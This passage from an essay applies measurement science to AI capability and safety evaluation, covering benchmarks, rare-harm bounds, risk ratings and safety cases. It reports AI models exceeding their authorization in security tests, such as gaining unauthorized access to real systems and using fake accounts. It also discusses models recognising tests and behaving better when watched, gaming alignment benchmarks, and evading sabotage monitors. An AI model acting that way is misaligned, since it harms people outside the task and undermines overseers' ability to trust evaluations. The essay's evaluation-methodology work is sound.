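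| Uncertain relations | Hardly: repeated runs settle which model scores higher | Partly: the order of close models can depend on the tasks and the curve | Yes: the order can depend on the benchmark |
| Few relations among the symbols | No: the scores are counts | Partly: equal ratios are not always equal steps | Yes: an order at most |
| No adequate theory | Yes | Yes: its growth is a trend, with no law behind it | Yes |

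Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is nearly as strong a measurement as a count of the papers in a database. But it gives little information about performance on other questions, a drawback it shares with defining a sheet's thickness as whatever the micrometer measures. Mathematical reasoning covers more than any fixed set of questions, but it is harder to measure, and it gets the same grade as intelligence on every feature in the earlier grading.

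The time horizon falls between the two. Its unit is clear, but its concept is only moderately so. METR publishes enough of its method for others to refit the horizon. It estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, which is poor accuracy for a reference standard. Averaging several attempts helps, but this is not possible for tasks that only experts have estimated.

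### Scores that predict without a theory

Wallach and colleagues say they are often told that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. This argument has some merit. People used thermoscopes to tell which of two baths was hotter long before they had a theory of heat, and an evaluator can similarly choose between two models without settling what reasoning is.

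Suppose a company wants a model to sort its customers' emails into ten categories. It picks 300 past emails at random, has its staff sort them by hand and tests two models on them. If one model sorts 270 correctly, the company can expect it to sort about 90 per cent of next month's emails correctly, with a standard uncertainty of 1.7 percentage points, as long as the company keeps receiving the same kinds of email. The measurement is not based on a theory and supports no claim about intelligence, but it is more useful for the company's purpose than any general benchmark would be.

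General scores have some predictive power too. Kearns's capability estimates predicted results on benchmarks that were not used to produce them, and Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the baseline. Desai and colleagues found the same patterns among models released before and after October 2024, so at least the relations between benchmarks had not changed in the newer models.

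It is less certain whether such scores predict anything outside benchmarks. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* lists as an open question how well tests before a model's release predict its performance afterwards. Wallach and colleagues argue that "kind of working" is no longer enough, because people use these models in a growing number of settings. Developers also have reasons to train for whatever the benchmark contains, which can raise the score without raising the capability, as drilling pupils for a test can.

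Forecasts are a harder test than held-out questions. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November the longest measured horizon was about a working week. The forecast was right about the direction but too low by roughly a factor of two, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is less exact.

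A high score on a physics benchmark does not predict every skill that research requires. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is good evidence that it will get the next well-posed calculation right. But Chandra and colleagues report from experience, without giving figures, that current models lack physicists' taste in choosing problems and rarely turn to a related, easier question when the original proves too hard. Their benchmark could not have detected either weakness, because the specialists had already chosen the questions.

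## Safety as a measurand

Before releasing a model, a developer has to assess whether it is safe as well as what it can do. People use the word "safe" for several properties, and also for a decision about them. Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The bank may call the chatbot safe because it seldom gives customers harmful advice, because it has no tendency to deceive them even when nobody would notice, or because little can go wrong when a clerk checks every transfer it prepares. The bank may also call it safe because the bank's directors have looked at the remaining risk and accepted it.

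| What "safe" may mean | What has the property | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A low rate of harmful outputs | the model, in a stated mix of uses | Yes, after defining a harmful output and the mix of uses |
| No dangerous dispositions | the model | Only by inference from its behaviour, as with anxiety |
| A low rate of harm in use | the model together with its users and safeguards | Yes, but the result changes when the users or safeguards do |
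| An acceptable risk | nothing: it is a decision | No, though measurements can inform it |

The rate of harmful outputs is closest to an ordinary measurand, but defining it requires choosing what counts as harm. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 answers from the bank's chatbot. One finds 12 harmful, and the other finds 40 because she also counts investment tips that don't mention the risk of loss. Neither has miscounted. The bank has to choose between the definitions, which is partly a moral decision, and after that the count is a matter of fact.

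A disposition is what something would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Sugar, for example, is soluble even in a dry jar. In a February 2026 report on sabotage, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described three ways in which a widely used model might help cause a catastrophe. It might pursue dangerous goals persistently and strategically, pursue them only in some situations, or make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. Three models, one of each kind, could all give 12 harmful answers in 10,000, so the developer couldn't tell from that rate which kind it had. The model that makes innocent mistakes would probably go on making them at the same rate after release, while the strategic one might do far more harm once it had the chance.

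A model tested on its own can also behave very differently from the system its customers use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on tests of whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 35). But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The figure therefore applies only to the model without those safeguards, on one kind of task. The safety of the whole system can also change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August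 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose. One harmful answer in a million may be tolerable on a recipe site and intolerable in a program that sets drug doses, and further testing would not settle where to draw the line. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) observes that benchmarks help people set minimum levels of performance but rarely define what level is adequate for a given policy. It also distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it. If the bank's clerks start trusting the chatbot and stop checking its transfers, more wrong payments will get through even though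 the chatbot's error rate hasn't changed.

### Harms that rarely happen

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot 3,000 times and finds no harmful answer. The formula that gave 1.8 points for a benchmark score, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an uncertainty of zero here because p, the observed rate, is zero. That can't be right, since a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably pass the same test. A better question is how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the chatbot fails with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

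p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the chatbot passes all 3,000 trials, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, because a chatbot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

| Trials, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
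| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to read all the answers, or about 28 years of full-time work.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the bank put 100 questions to the chatbot 30 times each, and the chatbot answers a given question the same way every time, the bank has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3 per cent.

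Even three million independent trials mean little if they don't resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of customers hold conversations lasting several hours, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in 5 per cent of those conversations and in no others. The overall rate is then 500 in a million, but testers who ask only single questions will never see a failure.

When failures are too rare to count in a short test, evaluators can split the failure rate into two factors. They estimate how often a dangerous situation arises, then put the model in that situation on purpose and measure how often it misbehaves. If a task like AISI's came up once in 50,000 uses, and the model misbehaved as often as in those 43 runs, there would be about four incidents in a million uses, or between two and seven given the interval. The method works only for situations that somebody has thought of, and the estimated frequency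 of the situation needs its own uncertainty.

A company can also search transcripts, the records of what its models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. They found the fourth in a set of transcripts they had missed. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

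This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish a rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is about 2,500 times lower mainly because it includes a vast number of transcripts with no sign of internet access, where such an incident could hardly have happened. The right denominator depends on what someone wants to predict. The scan was also imperfect. In its second stage, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, and it could share blind spots with the models under review.

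### When the model recognises the test

Finkelstein remarked in 2008 that people are not passive objects of investigation, since they know that someone is testing them. Language models may also detect that they are being tested, because their training data includes a great deal of text about tests of language models, and an artificial task can contain many cues that it is a test.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. In 3,000 tests, it would take 300 to be real and misbehave in about three of them. The measured rate would be 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind would give about the same result. The cold thermometer in the beaker also changed what it was measuring, but anyone can calculate that it cooled the water by 0.2 °C. To correct the model's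 measured rate, we would need to know how often it recognises a test, which nobody knows how to measure well.

The obvious way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to count the cases in which it writes in its reasoning that it suspects one. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to report such remarks with the results. It adds that their absence does not rule out recognition. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that recognition of tests might have weakened the assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how far its aims match those its developers intended.

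The same doubt affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being evaluated. Both predict the same scores but lead to opposite conclusions about how the newer models will behave outside a test.

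A model that recognizes a test can look either safer or less safe than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to a real company. Recognition could therefore raise or lower a measured rate, so an evaluator can't apply even a cautious correction in one direction.

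### One score for safety

"Safe" covers so many things that people may be tempted to average them. For example, an index might give equal weight to two tests of a chatbot, one for insulting replies and one for dangerous instructions.

| | Replies without insults | Replies without dangerous instructions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 99.99% | 97.5 |
| Model B | 99% | 99% | 99.0 |

Model B scores better overall, although it gives dangerous instructions a hundred times as often as model A. Model A scores better only if dangerous instructions count for more than about 80 per cent of the total. The index's designer has to decide how many insults are as bad as one set of dangerous instructions, much as an examination board has to choose the weights for combined marks. Finkelstein doubted that utility scores, which rest on similar judgements, were true measurement. He wrote that they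 measure only the value assigned to a thing by the person who sets the criterion, not the value of the thing itself. A safety index likewise reflects its designer's priorities as well as the model's behaviour, so it should be published with the separate scores, as an index of poverty should.

A safety score may also reflect general capability rather than anything specific to safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of training computation. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability at 0.8, capability accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in its scores. If the benchmark's reliability is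 0.9, another 10 per cent is noise, leaving at most about a quarter for anything distinctive about safety.

*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general advances in capability. This is a sensible way to decide which research deserves credit for safety, but it would be a poor definition of safety itself. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer, however strongly that improvement correlates with capability. Capability can also make a model more dangerous, for instance by helping a criminal write an attack they could not have written alone, so the relation between capability and safety can be positive or negative depending on the kind of harm.

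Later work raises other worries about these scores. The effect of answer format that Desai and colleagues found extends to benchmarks that test whether models refuse unsuitable requests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, scores would rise with little change in the disposition they are meant to measure.

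### Ratings in words

Companies have to make release decisions without a measurement of safety. Anthropic has published several risk assessments that state their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of catastrophe from models acting on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. In August the company raised its risk rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

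These ratings are ordered, but nobody can say whether "low" is twice as bad as "very low" or a hundred times as bad. A change of rating also doesn't show whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure. Finkelstein thought one of the chief practical strengths of measurement is that anyone with a result and its scale can repeat the measurement to check it. Outsiders can't do this with "low", because there is no published procedure for deriving the rating from the evidence.

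METR, the evaluator that developed the time horizon, tried to check the August rating by reading the arguments for it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

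A rating of "low" is weak evidence if it would have been the same had the risk been high. The reviewers had other grounds for agreeing, but those grounds depend on an upper limit to the models' capabilities, which is getting harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The results set a lower limit on the model's capabilities but not the upper limit that a safety argument of this kind needs. METR still thought the model probably could not carry out research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own, partly because of the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

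### A threshold as a definition of danger

Some companies avoid the word "safe" and instead name a capability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research and development, the use of AI to build better AI. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not, in its view, twice as fast. It said its models did not meet the threshold, but that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

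A threshold separates measurement from judgement better than a rating does. People can debate how much AI speeds up research, which is a question of fact, separately from deciding how much is too much. The threshold can change, as a poverty line can, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated versions of two thresholds among the changes since the previous report.

However, the speed-up itself is poorly defined. Nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI. Suppose AI makes programming five times as fast and changes nothing else. If programming used to take 60 per cent of researchers' time, research as a whole is 1.9 times as fast. If it took 70 per cent, research is 2.3 times as fast, so whether research has doubled in speed depends on that share. The speed-up also depends on whether "research" means finishing tasks or making progress, since some of the extra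 programs may not be worth writing.

Evidence from staff is also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report for relying on a survey of how employees used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

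By autumn METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had more access by then and had seen a good deal of private data, but this was not enough to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

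### Narrow measurands

One response is to replace safety with a narrower measurand that everyone can define. *Best Practice* takes this approach. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asks evaluators to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure and what they are leaving out, and then justify the claim that their tasks measure it. It also asks them to measure each component separately, state the uncertainty and record whether the model's safeguards were on.

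An evaluator who followed this advice might report that, with safeguards on, the model gave usable help with 14 of 2,000 specified requests for an attack on a computer network, as judged by two security specialists working separately. The evaluator would not report that the model is safe against misuse. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and a reader can see that the result does not cover biology or requests in other languages.

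To avoid flattering or unfair results when searching for the best way to prompt a model, the Network also advises evaluators to test prompts on one part of the questions, usually 70 to 80 per cent, and report the result only on questions they have not yet looked at. For risk assessment, evaluators may want the worst case instead of the average. The worst case is a different measurand, although it comes from the same answers.

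The difficulty is that the guidance mostly covers capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover three of the four things "safe" may mean, namely the dispositions, the whole system and the decision about risk. The Network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes before it dropped "safety" from its name, says it may deal with some of these areas later. It was reasonable to begin with what evaluators know how to do.

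Narrow definitions also encourage people to focus on whatever a program can score. The guidance warns that choosing to automate can favour these substitutes over what people care about. Somebody still has to decide whether 14 answers in 2,000 are too many, and a precise figure can make that decision look like part of the measurement.

### Structured arguments

Another response is to replace the number with an argument. A safety case, also used in other hazardous industries, is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divided into claims with evidence for each. Anthropic's August report has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that harm from known misalignment is low, and that the list of threats considered is sufficient.

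An argument can combine evidence that doesn't fit on a single scale, such as test scores, records of past models and the layout of a company's security. It can also address catastrophes that have never happened and so have no observed rate. A reviewer can dispute one step without rejecting the rest, as METR did. Kane's approach to validity works the same way.

The weak point is how the steps combine. Anthropic's third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It has four supporting claims. Two, based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment, are that such misalignment is unlikely. The other two, based on how the models were trained, are that it is only somewhat unlikely. Suppose "unlikely" means 10 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent. If the four lines of evidence are independent, and each starts from an even chance, they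 combine to give a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If they all depend on the same behaviour in tests that a model might recognise, the four together are little better than the best one alone, and the probability stays near 10 per cent. The ten resistors calibrated against one standard had the same problem, but their correlation was known.

The claim that the list of threats is sufficient has the same weakness as an uncertainty budget, because nobody can show that the list is complete by examining only what is on it. The company making the case also chooses which claims to defend. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She accepts that trade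 secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible, and the redactions in METR's November assessment support her point.

Narrow measurements can support some steps in such an argument. To support a claim that monitoring would catch sabotage, a company could plant 200 acts of sabotage in its own systems and count how many its monitors flag. If they flag 180, the detection rate for acts like these is 90 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of about 2 points. But the staff could plant only the kinds of sabotage they had thought of, and a model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to choose another kind.
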